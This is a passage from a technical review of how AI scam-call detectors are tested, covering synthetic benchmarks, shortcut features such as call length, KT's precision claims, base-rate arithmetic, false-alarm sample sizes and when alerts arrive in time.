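These results don't show that hearing the call helps, although that is one of the paper's main arguments, because the best audio models had trained on the dataset and the text models apparently had not. The voices are also synthetic, so any useful tone or background noise came from speech software, not from a nervous scammer or a busy call centre. Some of the low scores are suspicious. DeepSeek V3 was the best of the transcript-reading models at naming the scenario but scored 14.6 on the fraud question, where giving every call the same verdict would score roughly 30 to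 37. A model that understands the calls but scores below that range has probably misread the question or answered in a form the scoring program didn't expect.

The real-time version scored 88.9 after an average of 9 seconds, or 1.25 turns, of calls that lasted 48 seconds. In the invented call about the £640 payment, nine seconds would cover little more than the caller's greeting, and the real fraud desk could use the same greeting. If a model can usually tell scams from legitimate calls that early, the two kinds of call in TeleAntiFraud-28k probably open differently. Real scam and legitimate calls may also open differently, but a synthetic dataset can't establish that.

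According to *SAFE-QAQ*, the system now analyses over 70,000 calls a day. This volume suggests that the system is practical to run, but doesn't show how often it is right.

### One detector, two datasets

StreamFraudNet works with sound alone and is far smaller than a language model. Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, trained it on scripted English dialogues that speech software had read out in 47 voices. The system cuts a call into two-second pieces and looks at five at a time. A speech model called Wav2Vec2, which they left unchanged, turns each piece into a list of numbers. A small network reads the five lists in order and gives the ten-second window a fraud score between 0 and 1. The score for the whole call so far is a weighted average of the window scores, in which window i has the weight

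exp(q × scoreᵢ) / Σ exp(q × scoreⱼ).

The sum covers all windows heard so far, and the system learns q during training. If q is positive, suspicious windows count for more than ordinary ones, so a long stretch of small talk doesn't entirely dilute the effect of one suspicious window.

Vo and colleagues also trained and tested the design on TeleAntiFraud-28k, with much worse results.

| | Synthetic English calls | TeleAntiFraud-28k |
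|---|---|---|
| Training calls | 1,280 | 21,490 |
| Test calls | 320 | 7,021 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.995 | 0.810 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 71.3% |

It missed 39% of the scams among the Mandarin calls. A detector that labelled all of those test calls scams would be 53% accurate.

Both datasets use synthetic voices, so the drop doesn't show that the detector works on artificial calls and fails on real ones. The researchers also trained a new version for each language, so the results don't show whether the skill transfers from English to Mandarin. The Mandarin version used a different speech encoder and processed at most about a minute of each call, compared with a minute and a half for the English one. Any of these differences could have contributed to the drop.

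The comparison suggests that the English calls are easy. The Mandarin version had almost 17 times as much training data and still did worse. A similar network that reads the whole conversation at once reached a ROC-AUC of 0.999 on the English calls after training on only 512 of them. A near-perfect score on such an easy test provides little information about performance on harder calls.

### What call length can predict

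Vo and colleagues tested how well a detector could identify scam calls without listening to them. They trained a model that had two adjustable numbers and used only the length of each call. They did this three times from different random starting points and averaged the predictions. The averaged predictions had a ROC-AUC of 0.86, which means they ranked a randomly chosen scam call above a randomly chosen legitimate one about 86% of the time.

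Results varied widely between runs, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.41. Those figures fit two runs near 0.86 and one near 0.15, which would mean that one run learned the relationship backwards. The instability comes from the tiny model or its training, and a better model could still use the difference in length between the two groups of calls.

Call length here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset but isn't part of what makes a call fraudulent. A detector that relied on it would score well on the benchmark but do badly on real calls, because neither scammers nor legitimate callers would keep to the benchmark's call lengths.

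The 0.86 shows that 0.5 is too low a baseline, because a system can score well above 0.5 without recognising fraud. It doesn't prove that StreamFraudNet uses length. A direct test would pair each scam with a legitimate call of the same length and recalculate ROC-AUC within the pairs.

The results on partial calls come close to such a test. With calls cut off at ten seconds, which removes almost all differences in length, StreamFraudNet still scored 0.953, rising to 0.984 at 20 seconds and 0.996 at 60. So length can't be the main explanation for its performance, and most of the information it needs must be in the opening of the call. The same network without the short windows did slightly better at every point, so the windows allow frequent updates but don't make early verdicts more accurate.

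In an example call from the same paper, a fake officer says that the target's Social Security number has been suspended, and the first window scores 1.00. Later he insists that the target must deal with him directly and not visit an office, which is a classic way to isolate a victim, and that window scores 0.16. The target's question about the usual procedure for a suspended number scores 0.9996. Vo and colleagues conclude that the window scores behave like those of a keyword-triggered detector. This is one call, and nobody trained the system to mark the suspicious moments within a call. Still, a customer asking a real official about a suspended number would use much the same words as this target.

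Controls for length take little work, and more developers should report them. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) tested a detector for text chats on a benchmark where the median scam had 14 turns and the median legitimate conversation had 8. They reported results separately for short, medium and long conversations. Recall was between 96% and 100% in each group, and the false-positive rate never exceeded 5%. This is reasonable evidence that the detector doesn't rely mainly on length, though it could still rely on other shortcuts.

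### When the story changes

Vocabulary is a harder shortcut to remove, because scammers do use certain words until they switch to others. Ma, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Continuously Evolving Scam Calls under Limited Annotation*, give an example from a Chinese recruitment platform. Scammers first offered jobseekers training for careers in software testing, then switched to live-stream selling, which had become popular. The trick was the same, but a classifier that had learned to associate "software" with fraud would miss the new version.

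They fine-tuned a classifier on calls from May. Its F1 score was 0.93 on other calls from the same period but below 0.01 on calls from July. A developer who tested it only on May calls would have missed this failure. Techniques designed to help classifiers cope with changes in the data raised the July score to 0.08 at best.

Ma and colleagues did better by giving large language models written rules. For each type of scam, experts described what the calls have in common, such as urging somebody to change industry and offering training. A small model first picks out calls that might be relevant. A larger one compares them with the scam rule, then looks for signs of a genuine recruiter, such as a specific office address or an invitation to an interview. This method reached an F1 score of 0.47 on the July calls, compared with 0.22 without the rules. The rules still apply when scammers switch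 to a different industry, but they fail when a scammer learns to give an address.

Wu and colleagues take the idea further in their 2026 classifier, for which experts define a set of stable cues in advance. The system checks which cues are present in the transcript and applies logical rules to them to decide whether the call is fraudulent. For the invented bank call, one cue might be that the caller claims to represent a bank, and another that he asks for a security code. A call from the real fraud desk would contain only the first, so a rule requiring both would not flag it. Wu and colleagues report that their system is more robust than traditional classifiers when the service context changes. Errors are also easier to trace, because a reviewer can see which cue the system missed. However, the system would miss a scam whose tactics nobody has defined as cues.

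### Police calls from one script

*SCRIPTMIND* uses real scam calls, which makes its results more persuasive in one respect. The calls come from 571 cases released by the Korean National Police Agency, in which the caller poses as a prosecutor. The researchers cut these into 11,356 excerpts and added the same number of legitimate examples. After fine-tuning, a Korean model with 10.8 billion parameters was 98% accurate, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, 70% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 67% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, none of which had extra training.

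The commercial models missed almost no scams, and nearly all their errors were false alarms. The paper reports false alarms as a share of all test cases, but half of those cases are legitimate, so the false-positive rates are about twice the reported figures. They are roughly 20% for GPT-4o, 58% for Gemini and 66% for Claude, compared with 2% for the fine-tuned model. These commercial models are well out of date. In June 2026, Kim and colleagues reported accuracies of 97% and 87% for two commercial models on their own scam scenarios, and the models still missed some scams.

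All the legitimate examples are police summonses, which is sensible because a system that looks for fake prosecutors could easily mistake a real summons for fraud. But the fine-tuned model trained on the same scenario, so it could have reached 98% by learning what this particular summons sounds like. Its accuracy on legitimate calls from a court, a tax office or a bank is unknown.

The transcripts may also contain a shortcut unrelated to either script. In the paper's example of a scam excerpt, the word "address" in brackets replaces details the police removed, and the excerpt starts in the middle of the conversation. The legitimate example starts with a greeting, ends with a goodbye and has names and a police station written out in full. If the rest of the data looks like this, a model could separate the two classes by the brackets alone. Testers could check for this by using the same placeholders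 and cuts in both kinds of transcript and running the model again. They should also keep all excerpts from one call on the same side of the training split, since each scam call supplied about 20.

A model can reach the right verdict while understanding little of the call. Kang and colleagues presented a benchmark at the LREC language-resources conference in May 2026. Some large open-source models performed consistently across several of its tasks, but models of every size were weak at naming topics and recognising dialogue structure, so larger models alone would probably not fix this. A detector might not need these skills to catch a scam that follows a familiar script, but it is more likely to need them when the order of events is suspicious, as when a caller sends a code and then asks for it.

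### Legitimate conversations that look like scams

A benchmark's legitimate conversations matter as much as its scams. If the legitimate conversations are about restaurant bookings and holidays, a detector can score well by flagging any mention of money. *Towards Reliable and Practical Phishing Detection* (2025), which introduced a Korean dataset covering six types of phishing, stresses the need for an accurate comparison group. It also tests detectors on types of attack absent from training.

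Adnan and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with a detector for text chats that uses several language-model agents. One agent keeps a running summary of the conversation, and another checks the phone numbers and web links that the sender provides. On 150 legitimate conversations, mostly from public collections of everyday dialogue, the detector raised four false alarms (2.7%). The researchers then wrote 76 legitimate conversations that open like scams, including genuine bank alerts, relatives asking for help and colleagues arranging gift cards. The detector flagged five of these (6.6%).

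This is the right kind of test, but 76 conversations are too few for firm conclusions. The 95% confidence interval for the 6.6% false alarm rate runs from 2.8% to 14.5%. It overlaps with the interval for the 2.7% rate in ordinary conversations, which runs from 1.0% to 6.7%. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real difference between 2.7% and 6.6%, the researchers would need about 450 conversations of each kind.

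The results for individual situations are even less certain. The detector flagged none of the ten bank alerts, the kind of call the woman in the invented example might get from her real bank, but with only ten cases the true false-positive rate could be as high as 28%. It flagged two of the ten wrong-number conversations, with an interval of about 6% to 51%.

The people who built the detector also wrote the test conversations, and adding more conversations would narrow these intervals without fixing that problem. A confidence interval covers only chance variation in the sample, so at best it applies to other conversations the same people might have written. Adnan and colleagues call 6.6% a realistic upper bound on false alarms in use, but the evidence doesn't support that. Their own interval goes up to 14.5%, and real bank alerts could be harder to tell from scams than invented ones.

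The true rate could also be lower. The researchers left phone numbers, links and email addresses out of the 76 conversations, so the agent that verifies them had nothing to check. On the main benchmark, removing that agent raised the false-positive rate from 2.7% to 6.7%. Genuine bank alerts that include a checkable number might therefore cause fewer false alarms than the test suggests. A phone monitor would often lack these details too, because a caller may never mention a number or link.

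### When real calls can't be shared

Researchers who use synthetic calls can reasonably reply that privacy leaves them little choice. They can also publish a synthetic benchmark, so others can check the results and compare systems on the same calls.

Synthetic calls are adequate for some purposes. Vo and colleagues used them to show that StreamFraudNet, running on an ordinary laptop processor, can process audio at least twice as fast as it arrives, and that speed would hardly change with real scammers. Failures on synthetic calls are also informative, because a monitor that misses a clearly spoken, scripted request for a security code is unlikely to do better over a bad line with two people interrupting each other. Success is much less informative, because a real call may lack whatever made the synthetic one easy.

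Synthetic calls are better than recordings for finding out what a monitor responds to, because a tester can change one detail at a time. Two recordings almost never differ in only one detail. A tester could write two versions of the invented bank call that are identical until the last sentence, where the caller either asks for the six-digit code or tells the woman never to share it and to ring the number on her card. A monitor that gives both versions the same verdict isn't responding to the request. The tester can then keep the request and change the caller's accent, the story or the length of the call, none of which should affect the verdict.

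Tests on synthetic calls can't establish how many scams a monitor will catch in use or how many honest callers it will flag. Those rates depend on what real callers say and how often they say it, and a synthetic dataset contains only its creators' guesses about both.

Ma and colleagues measured how far off such guesses can be. They couldn't release their real calls, so they had a language model rewrite them and published the result. The same detector had an F1 score of 0.85 on the synthetic calls and 0.47 on the real ones.

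The gap in F1 exaggerates the difference in performance. Scams made up 9.7% of the synthetic test set but only 1.3% of the real one, and a lower share of scams reduces precision and therefore F1. The false-positive rate, calculated from the published figures, was about 2% on both sets. The remaining difference is in recall, which was 0.88 on the synthetic calls and 0.71 on the real ones. One likely reason is that the language model was instructed to change background details, such as the industry, but keep the core of each scam the same, whereas real scams can differ in their core too.

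The methods ranked in broadly the same order on both sets, with fine-tuned classifiers worst, ordinary prompting next, and the method with expert rules best. Developers could therefore use synthetic calls to discard weak designs, as long as they don't treat the best score as a forecast of performance on real calls.

Testing on real calls doesn't require publishing them. The recruitment platform tells its users that it may record calls, and removed personal details before sharing transcripts with the researchers. The *SCRIPTMIND* team trained and ran its models inside a closed police network. A bank or phone company could likewise run an outside developer's monitor on its own systems and release only the error counts for each type of call. Outsiders would have to trust the company's labels, so an independent reviewer should check a sample on site. The company would need to repeat the test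 regularly, because the classifier that failed on the July calls had excellent results on calls from May.

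## How many alarms would be right at the real rate of scam calls?

KT, a South Korean phone company, has published results from a monitor that runs on its customers' real calls. The software transcribes the calls and uses a small language model to look for statements linked to financial fraud, according to Mobile World Live's *KT trials voice phishing detection*. KT announced a "detection accuracy" of 90.3% after two months of operation in early 2025, and 97.2% by the last quarter of that year.

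### What the 90.3% measures

asiae.co.kr's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage* gives KT's account. KT analysed 1,528 calls that the monitor had flagged as "Caution" or "Danger". It confirmed 392 of them, about a quarter, because the number was on a police blacklist or the caller was impersonating a prosecutor or police officer. KT also estimated that it had prevented losses of about 16 billion won. That is 392 times the average loss in a Korean voice-phishing case (41 million won), so it assumes that everyone who received one of those calls would otherwise have paid.

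All 1,528 calls had triggered an alert, so the 90.3% appears to be precision, meaning that about 1,380 of the alerts were right. It can't be accuracy in the usual sense, which also counts verdicts on unflagged calls. Precision doesn't count missed scams, so a monitor that caught only one scam in ten could have the same figure. Only 392 alerts met the two criteria KT named, and it is unclear how KT decided that the other 988 or so were right. Counting only the 392 as right, precision would be 26%.

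Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* criticises KT for not saying how many legitimate calls were wrongly flagged. KT had said only that some calls about bills and payments caused false alarms. The criticism is fair, although the article treats the 90% figure as recall when it describes the software as 90% successful at identifying actual scams. It also quotes a version of the announcement that describes the 1,528 calls as "verifiable". KT may therefore have issued other alerts that it couldn't check, and verification bias could make the checkable ones look better than the rest.

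KT's later figures allow a rough estimate of the missing rate. The company analysed 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025, according to asiae.co.kr's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition*, or about 5.5 million in two months at a steady pace. If the monitor raised only those 1,528 alerts, the 148 wrong ones amount to one false alarm in 37,000 calls, or 0.003%. That would be an excellent rate, but any wrong alerts that KT couldn't check would raise it.

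KT aimed to raise its accuracy figure from 91.6% to 95% in the next version, using a model trained on more than 25,000 voice-phishing recordings, asiae.co.kr reported. The eventual 97.2% could reflect a better model or a stricter threshold, which would raise precision but let more scams through. It isn't possible to tell which from KT's figures.

### Other Korean alerts

South Korea's other two carriers also warn customers during calls, as does Samsung's phone app. Kim's *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time* describes two levels of warning on Samsung phones, one for a suspected scam and one for a detected scam. The feature is on by default on recent models and covers calls with unknown numbers. SK Telecom's app also has two levels and warns with pop-ups, sounds and vibration.

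The carriers' figures are hard to compare. GSMA's *Case Study Real time On device Vishing Detection and Anti DeepVoice Protection* (2025) credits LG U+ with 95% "detection accuracy" and about 5,500 detections a month. But GSMA's *Case Study* on the same company reports that its artificial-voice detector found over 5,500 calls with manipulated voices in its first month. If the two figures refer to the same calls, they count calls with artificial voices, some of which may come from honest callers.

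All three carriers now also compare callers' voices with those of known criminals. These comparisons had produced 5,782 "dangerous voice" alerts by September 2026, according to *AI 보이스피싱 탐지, 대통령상 받았다* (박, 2026), but that total doesn't show how many of the alerts were correct.

A common test would help, but the standard that a Korean industry body adopted on 4 December 2026 is narrower. It tests whether software can still find a watermark in AI-generated speech when the audio is noisy or degraded (박, 2026, *AI 보이스피싱 탐지 기준 생긴다*). A monitor could pass that test and still flag every call about an unpaid bill.

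### From error rates to precision

Kim also reports that KT counted 3,000 prevented scams in more than 46.8 million calls over the whole of 2025, or about one scam in 15,600 calls. If those 3,000 calls really were scams, the true rate is at least this high, because the count leaves out every scam the monitor missed. It may also leave out alerts that KT believed were correct but couldn't confirm. The 392 confirmed scams of early 2025 amount to about one in 14,000 calls, close to the rate for the year, whereas the 1,380 supposedly correct alerts amount to one in 4,000.

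Precision follows from three numbers. If π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the monitor correctly flags a share πr of all calls and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)f. So

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to 46.8 million calls, assuming a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These are illustrative values, since KT has published neither.

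| Prevalence | Scam calls | Scams caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 15,600 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 46,797 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,560 | 30,000 | 27,000 | 46,770 | 37% |

At the lower prevalence, a monitor that correctly clears 99.9% of legitimate calls would therefore raise about 17 false alarms for every scam it caught. Catching every scam would raise precision only from 5.5% to 6.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 10.3%.

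*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders, which is a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. Even if the software detected all 20, a third of its alarms would be wrong if it also flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be right.

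When five models from Shen and colleagues judged synthetic calls turn by turn, four had a precision between 0.70 and 0.77. GPT-4's published scores imply that half the test calls were scams and that it wrongly flagged about 30% of the legitimate ones. With one scam in 15,600 calls, the same formula gives about 4,700 false alarms for each scam caught. Real traffic would produce fewer, because the test's legitimate calls were deliberately written around suspicious words such as "payment". GPT-4 raised no false alarms on transcripts of real calls, but there were too few of them to detect a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

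The odds that a flagged call is a scam equal the odds before the alert multiplied by r/f, which is 900 in the table. *HALLMARK* (2026) shows that this ratio can be much lower for a language model on a different task, spotting made-up citations. If 2% of citations are fake, 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are right, so a flag roughly doubles the odds. *HALLMARK* also notes that the model with the highest precision stays the same at any prevalence. A benchmark with too many scams can therefore still rank monitors correctly by precision, if their recall and false-positive rates carry over to real calls.

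Precision also falls when other defences reduce the number of scam calls. A year after the Korean government introduced a package of measures against voice phishing, recorded cases had fallen from 20,900 to 12,554, according to 박's article on the carriers' alerts. If scam calls fell by the same 40%, precision in the table's first row would drop from 5.5% to 3.3% even if the monitor didn't change. The package also included emergency blocking of numbers, according to mt.co.kr's *Voice phishing incidents decline for 10th consecutive month…Losses down by 43%* (2026), so the fall in cases isn't good evidence for call alerts in particular.

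### How many legitimate calls a test needs

Suppose a carrier wants at least half of its alerts to be right. With 90% recall and one scam in 15,600 calls, the monitor must raise no more false alarms than it catches scams, so the false-positive rate can't exceed

f = πr / (1 − π) ≈ 0.006%,

or about one legitimate call in 17,000.

To show that a monitor is this good, a tester needs a large number of legitimate calls. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarm in n independent calls is (1 − f)ⁿ. The tester can rule out a given rate with 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%, which happens at

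n ≈ −ln(0.05) / f ≈ 3 / f.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the rate above, it requires about 52,000 legitimate calls with no false alarms. One false alarm would raise the requirement to about 82,000.

Public benchmarks are far smaller. The TeleAntiFraud-28k test set that Vo and colleagues used has about 3,300 legitimate calls. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of 0.09%, and at that rate about 94% of its alerts would be wrong. A perfect score on Adnan and colleagues' 76 scam-like conversations would rule out only false-positive rates above about 4%.

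The 52,000 calls are also a minimum. A monitor whose true rate was half the limit would raise 1.5 false alarms on average in that many calls, and would have only a 22% chance of raising none. To avoid rejecting good monitors, a tester needs to use a larger sample and allow a few false alarms.

A phone company could collect this sample easily. KT's monitor processed well over 100,000 calls a day in 2025, and estimating a false-positive rate requires checking only the calls that trigger an alert. Nobody has to listen to the other 52,000, because the few scams among them barely change the denominator. But the sample should cover several months and many callers, not a single day's traffic, because calls about unpaid bills probably cluster around due dates, and the same company may make thousands of them from one script, so they aren't independent.

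### Rates from real traffic

A few developers have published error rates for language-model classifiers on real traffic, though for other tasks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a filter against misuse of an AI model refused 0.05% of production traffic. Nearly all of that traffic was presumably harmless, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. If a call monitor had that false-positive rate and 90% recall, about 10% of its alarms would be right at KT's lower prevalence. A call monitor might not achieve that rate, because ordinary calls from banks probably resemble fraud more closely than ordinary chatbot requests resemble misuse.

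*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) is a better example of how to report such errors. The study used a language model to find posts in which AI agents revealed details about their owners, and human reviewers checked 600 of the flagged posts. They rejected 12% of the high-confidence flags and 41% of the medium-confidence ones. The paper calls these false-positive rates, but they are shares of flagged posts, so precision was 88% and 59%. The reviewers also read 361 unflagged posts and found six that the model had missed.

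KT gave one combined figure for its "Caution" and "Danger" alerts. If the two alerts differ in precision as much as the two confidence levels in that study, customers need to know the precision of each.

User reports could help to find missed scams, which are too rare for a small random check to catch reliably. SK Telecom's app has let customers report unwanted calls to a government agency since 30 September 2026, and about 1,300 reports arrived in the first month, according to *SKT 에이닷 음성스팸 신고 '1300건'⋯KISA, "이통사와 협업 음성스팸 분석 성과* (최, 2026). The agency uses the reports to choose numbers to block. SK Telecom could also check whether its monitor missed any reported calls that turned out to be scams. This would find some missed scams, but it wouldn't give a reliable estimate of recall, because many victims never report.

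### Choosing a threshold by cost

An alert that is right 5% of the time may still be worth showing. Suppose p is the probability that a particular call is a scam. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a legitimate call, and C_FN the cost of failing to act on a scam, meaning the loss that the action would have prevented. Acting is worthwhile when the expected loss prevented exceeds the expected cost of a mistake:

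p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which is the same as

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold therefore depends on what the monitor does after it flags a call. The costs in this table are invented, and the losses are averages that allow for people who would have hung up anyway.

| Action | Cost if the call is legitimate | Loss prevented if it is a scam | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent log | £0.01 | £1 | 1% |
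| On-screen warning | £1 | £50 | 2% |
| Disconnected call | £50 | £100 | 33% |

A silent log protects nobody during the call, but may help to block the number later. It does little harm if it stores only the number and the time, and much more if it keeps a recording. A warning would briefly worry the woman in the invented bank call and perhaps lead her to call her bank back. Disconnecting the call could cut her off from the real fraud desk while a thief was emptying her account.

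The 33% threshold compares disconnecting the call with doing nothing. A monitor that can also show a warning should compare disconnecting with warning. Disconnecting prevents another £50 of losses if the call is a scam and costs another £49 if it is legitimate, so it is better than a warning only when p exceeds about 49%.

These thresholds apply to individual calls, but precision is an average over all flagged calls. A monitor with 5% precision could be flagging a few near-certain scams and many calls whose chance of being a scam is well below 2%, where a warning does more harm than good.

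The formula also requires a real probability, and a model's confidence score usually isn't one. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of scam and legitimate calls gives a call a score of 0.99. If the score is right for that mix, the evidence favours a scam by 99 to 1. But if only one real call in 15,600 is a scam, the probability is about 0.6%, too low to justify even the silent log in the table. A warning would be worthwhile only if the score reached about 0.997.

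### Stronger action on better evidence

Another option is to wait for more evidence before doing anything drastic. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes this for computer networks, where acting on every signal is costly because so few users are hackers. K Bank, a Korean online bank, could do something similar. According to asiae.co.kr's *K Bank Prevents Voice Phishing Damage with AI*, the bank receives KT's alerts and can delay or block a transfer while it checks with the customer.

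Suppose 5.5% of flagged calls are scams, and a transfer to a new account is 100 times as likely after a flagged scam call as after a false alarm. Seeing such a transfer would raise the probability of fraud from 5.5% to 85%. The ratio of 100 is invented and could be far lower in practice, because KT's known false alarms include calls about unpaid bills, and people often make a payment after those calls too. K Bank would have to measure the ratio among flagged calls, not among customers in general.

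Blocking a phone number is even more drastic, because it stops every call from that number. Korean police and phone companies run a system called Circuit Breaker, which blocks suspected phishing numbers at once and suspends service if nobody objects within seven days. According to Digital Today, it has blocked 9,822 numbers on KT's network since January 2026. The number of successful objections would give a lower limit on wrongful blocks. Police received 25% fewer phishing reports in the six weeks after the joint effort than in the six weeks before it, but cases were already falling nationally, so the blocks may not explain the whole drop.

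### When people stop believing warnings

Axelsson worried most about the person who receives the alarms. He cited studies of power stations, factories and ships which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false. Shen and colleagues also warn that people may ignore a call monitor or turn it off after too many false alerts.

A plant operator may hear alarms all day, but a phone owner would rarely hear one. Suppose a customer receives ten monitored calls a week. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, she would get a false alarm about once every two years. At one scam in 15,600 calls, she would receive a scam call only once in 30 years, so nearly every alert would be wrong. The greater danger for her is that her only previous warning was about a genuine call, rather than that warnings become tiresome.

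Some people will also get more false alarms than others. Someone who regularly receives calls about overdue bills could get several false alarms in a month, and KT's plan to exempt known legitimate numbers could help such people most. But a scammer who displays an exempted number may escape the monitor.

More warnings per call aren't necessarily better either. In the listening experiment from *SCRIPTMIND*, a single alert when the fake prosecutor asked for financial information had most of the effect on suspicion that predictions throughout the call had (an average of 6.00 versus 6.27), with far fewer interruptions. But each person heard only one scam, so the experiment can't show how they would react to an alert after several false ones.

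The latest version of KT's monitor, from November 2026, shows customers why it flagged a call (차, 2026, *KT, AI로 보이스피싱 잡는다…고객보호 브랜드 ‘안심365’ 선봬*). Seeing the reason could make false alarms less damaging, because a customer who reads that the caller asked about a payment can realise the call is about her electricity bill. But if she reads the reason out to a scammer, it could also give him something specific to explain away. KT could test both effects by showing reasons to a random half of its customers, then comparing how often each half hangs up on confirmed scams and on legitimate callers.

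## How early must a monitor act, and how is that measured?

Suppose that in the invented call about the £640 payment, the caller asks for the six-digit code at 45 seconds, the woman finishes reading it out at 60 seconds, and the thief's transfer goes through at 75. A monitor that flags the call at 80 seconds has classified it correctly, and a benchmark that scores whole calls would give it full credit, but the flag came too late to stop the transfer. Her bank may still be able to recall the money, and the flag may help to block the caller's number.

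### Ways to measure earliness

Detection delay is the time between the first evidence of fraud in a call and the monitor's flag. To measure it, somebody has to mark when that evidence appears. Vo and colleagues couldn't calculate it for StreamFraudNet because their datasets label only whole calls. They measured processing speed instead, but a monitor can process each second of audio instantly and still need a minute of conversation to recognise the fraud. Annotators might also disagree about when the evidence first appears. In the invented call, the fraud begins when the man says he works for the bank, but a listener can't tell that this is false.

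Pre-request intervention means a warning or check before the caller first makes the harmful request. It is easier to measure because a request is easier to find in a transcript. This standard is stricter than necessary to protect the woman, since a warning at 50 seconds would come after the request but before she had read out the whole code.

Some scams open with the request. In the first line of one example from *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, the caller says that a gang abroad is holding the target's son, and demands a million yuan immediately. None of the three risk scores shown for that line is above 0.13. No monitor could have warned the target before the demand, but a monitor that recognised the demand as a scam could still have warned them before they arranged the payment.

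It can also be unclear which request is the harmful one. In another example from the same benchmark, a fake customer-service agent offers a coupon for downloading an app, sends a link, and then asks for a small payment to release the coupon. One risk score rises from 0.30 at the greeting to 0.99 when he sends the link, two of his turns before he mentions the payment. Another stays at 0.02 until the payment request and then jumps to 0.99. The first score gives an early warning if the payment is the harm, but if the app is malicious, the harmful request came when he offered the coupon, and that score was only 0.66 at that point.

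Measuring accuracy on partial calls requires no such judgement. The tester cuts every call at the same point and scores the verdicts, as Vo and colleagues did when they measured a ROC-AUC of 0.953 after ten seconds. But ten seconds is early in the bank call, while in the kidnapping call the caller has already made the demand by then. So the score doesn't measure how many people would be warned in time. To measure that, testers need to know when the target complied in each call. They could get those times from police recordings of real victims, but not from honeypot recordings.

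### What the opening lines give away

*Anatomy of a Scam Call* tested how well software could predict from a caller's opening lines whether the call would escalate. ROC-AUC was 0.72 after the first line and 0.87 by the eighth.

A bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, did as well as a fine-tuned language model, most likely because the callers recycled their scripts, so certain words at the start of a call reliably indicated what would follow. Such a classifier needs little computation, so a phone could run it on every call and use a larger model only on the suspicious ones. But the result suggests that both systems were mainly recognising familiar scripts, and a scammer with a new script could defeat either. The language model might still do better later in a call, when the order of events matters more.

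These ROC-AUC values are too low to justify a warning on their own. If the software's scores for escalating and non-escalating calls follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 7% of escalating calls at a false-positive rate of 1% with a ROC-AUC of 0.72, and about 23% with 0.87. The test measured escalation, so it doesn't show how well the opening lines separate a fake fraud desk from a real one.

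*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in customer-service conversations, where software tries to identify which scam a customer is describing. The first turns often contain only greetings and identity checks, and the useful evidence may take several turns to appear. The study also linked 3,809 incidents to a single campaign that used all 18 of the scam stories the study identified. A monitor that can detect only some of a group's openings could therefore miss many of its calls.

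### Waiting for clearer evidence

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting. The "UNCERTAIN" option that Shen and colleagues gave their detector has this effect. With it, the precision of one model, ERNIE, rose from 0.70 to 0.85 on synthetic calls, while its recall fell from 1.00 to 0.94. Judging from the published scores, ERNIE wrongly flagged about 41% of the legitimate calls without the option and 16% with it.

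Waiting also delayed correct alerts. In one of the scam calls, a fake police officer says he is investigating credit card fraud. The original detector flagged the call at the sixth utterance, after the phrases "personal information" and "credit card fraud". The version with the extra option waited until the tenth, when the caller asked for identity card details. Only the earlier alert counts as pre-request intervention, but it relied on phrases that a real investigator would also use. The later alert had better evidence and could still have reached the target before they answered.

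### Many checks in one call

A live monitor judges the same call repeatedly, so its chance of wrongly flagging a legitimate call grows with each check. With a 1% false alarm rate per check and independent checks, it would flag 26% of legitimate calls at least once over 30 checks and 70% over 120. To wrongly flag only 1% of legitimate 30-check calls, it could raise a false alarm on about one check in 3,000.

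Real checks are correlated because each covers much of the same speech as the last. StreamFraudNet's neighbouring windows share eight of their ten seconds. False flags therefore tend to come in runs. Thirty checks with a 1% error rate produce an average of 0.3 false flags per legitimate call, however the flags are spread. If the flags come in runs of five, there are 0.06 runs per call, and about 6% of legitimate calls get a false alarm. If the monitor flags either every check in a call or none, 1% of legitimate calls get a false alarm.

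A rate of 1% per check could therefore mean false alarms in 1% of calls or in 26%. To find out which, testers have to run the monitor through complete legitimate calls of realistic length and count those with at least one alert. The sample size is the number of calls, because verdicts within a call aren't independent. A test with no false alarms in 1,000 calls rules out only per-call rates above about 0.3%, even if it produced 30,000 verdicts.

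The monitor could wait for two flags in a row before alerting anyone. If errors were independent, this would cut false alarms from 26% of calls to about 0.3%. If errors came in runs of five, it would prevent no false alarms and would still delay correct alerts by one check.

Repeated checks also give a monitor more chances to catch a scam. On real recordings, all five models that Shen and colleagues tested had higher recall when they checked turn by turn than when they judged the finished transcript once. Recall was 1.00 live and 0.87 on finished transcripts for ERNIE, and 0.98 and 0.72 for Doubao. The finished transcripts contained more evidence, so the extra chances probably explain much of the difference. But a live test that counts a flag at any point as a success will also count flags that came too late.

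### Five models and a rental scam

Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, measured timing separately from detection. They constructed 300 text conversations in which a renter tries to secure a home, based on 20 fictional situations. Each situation has a legitimate version and four fraudulent ones, which differ in what is wrong:

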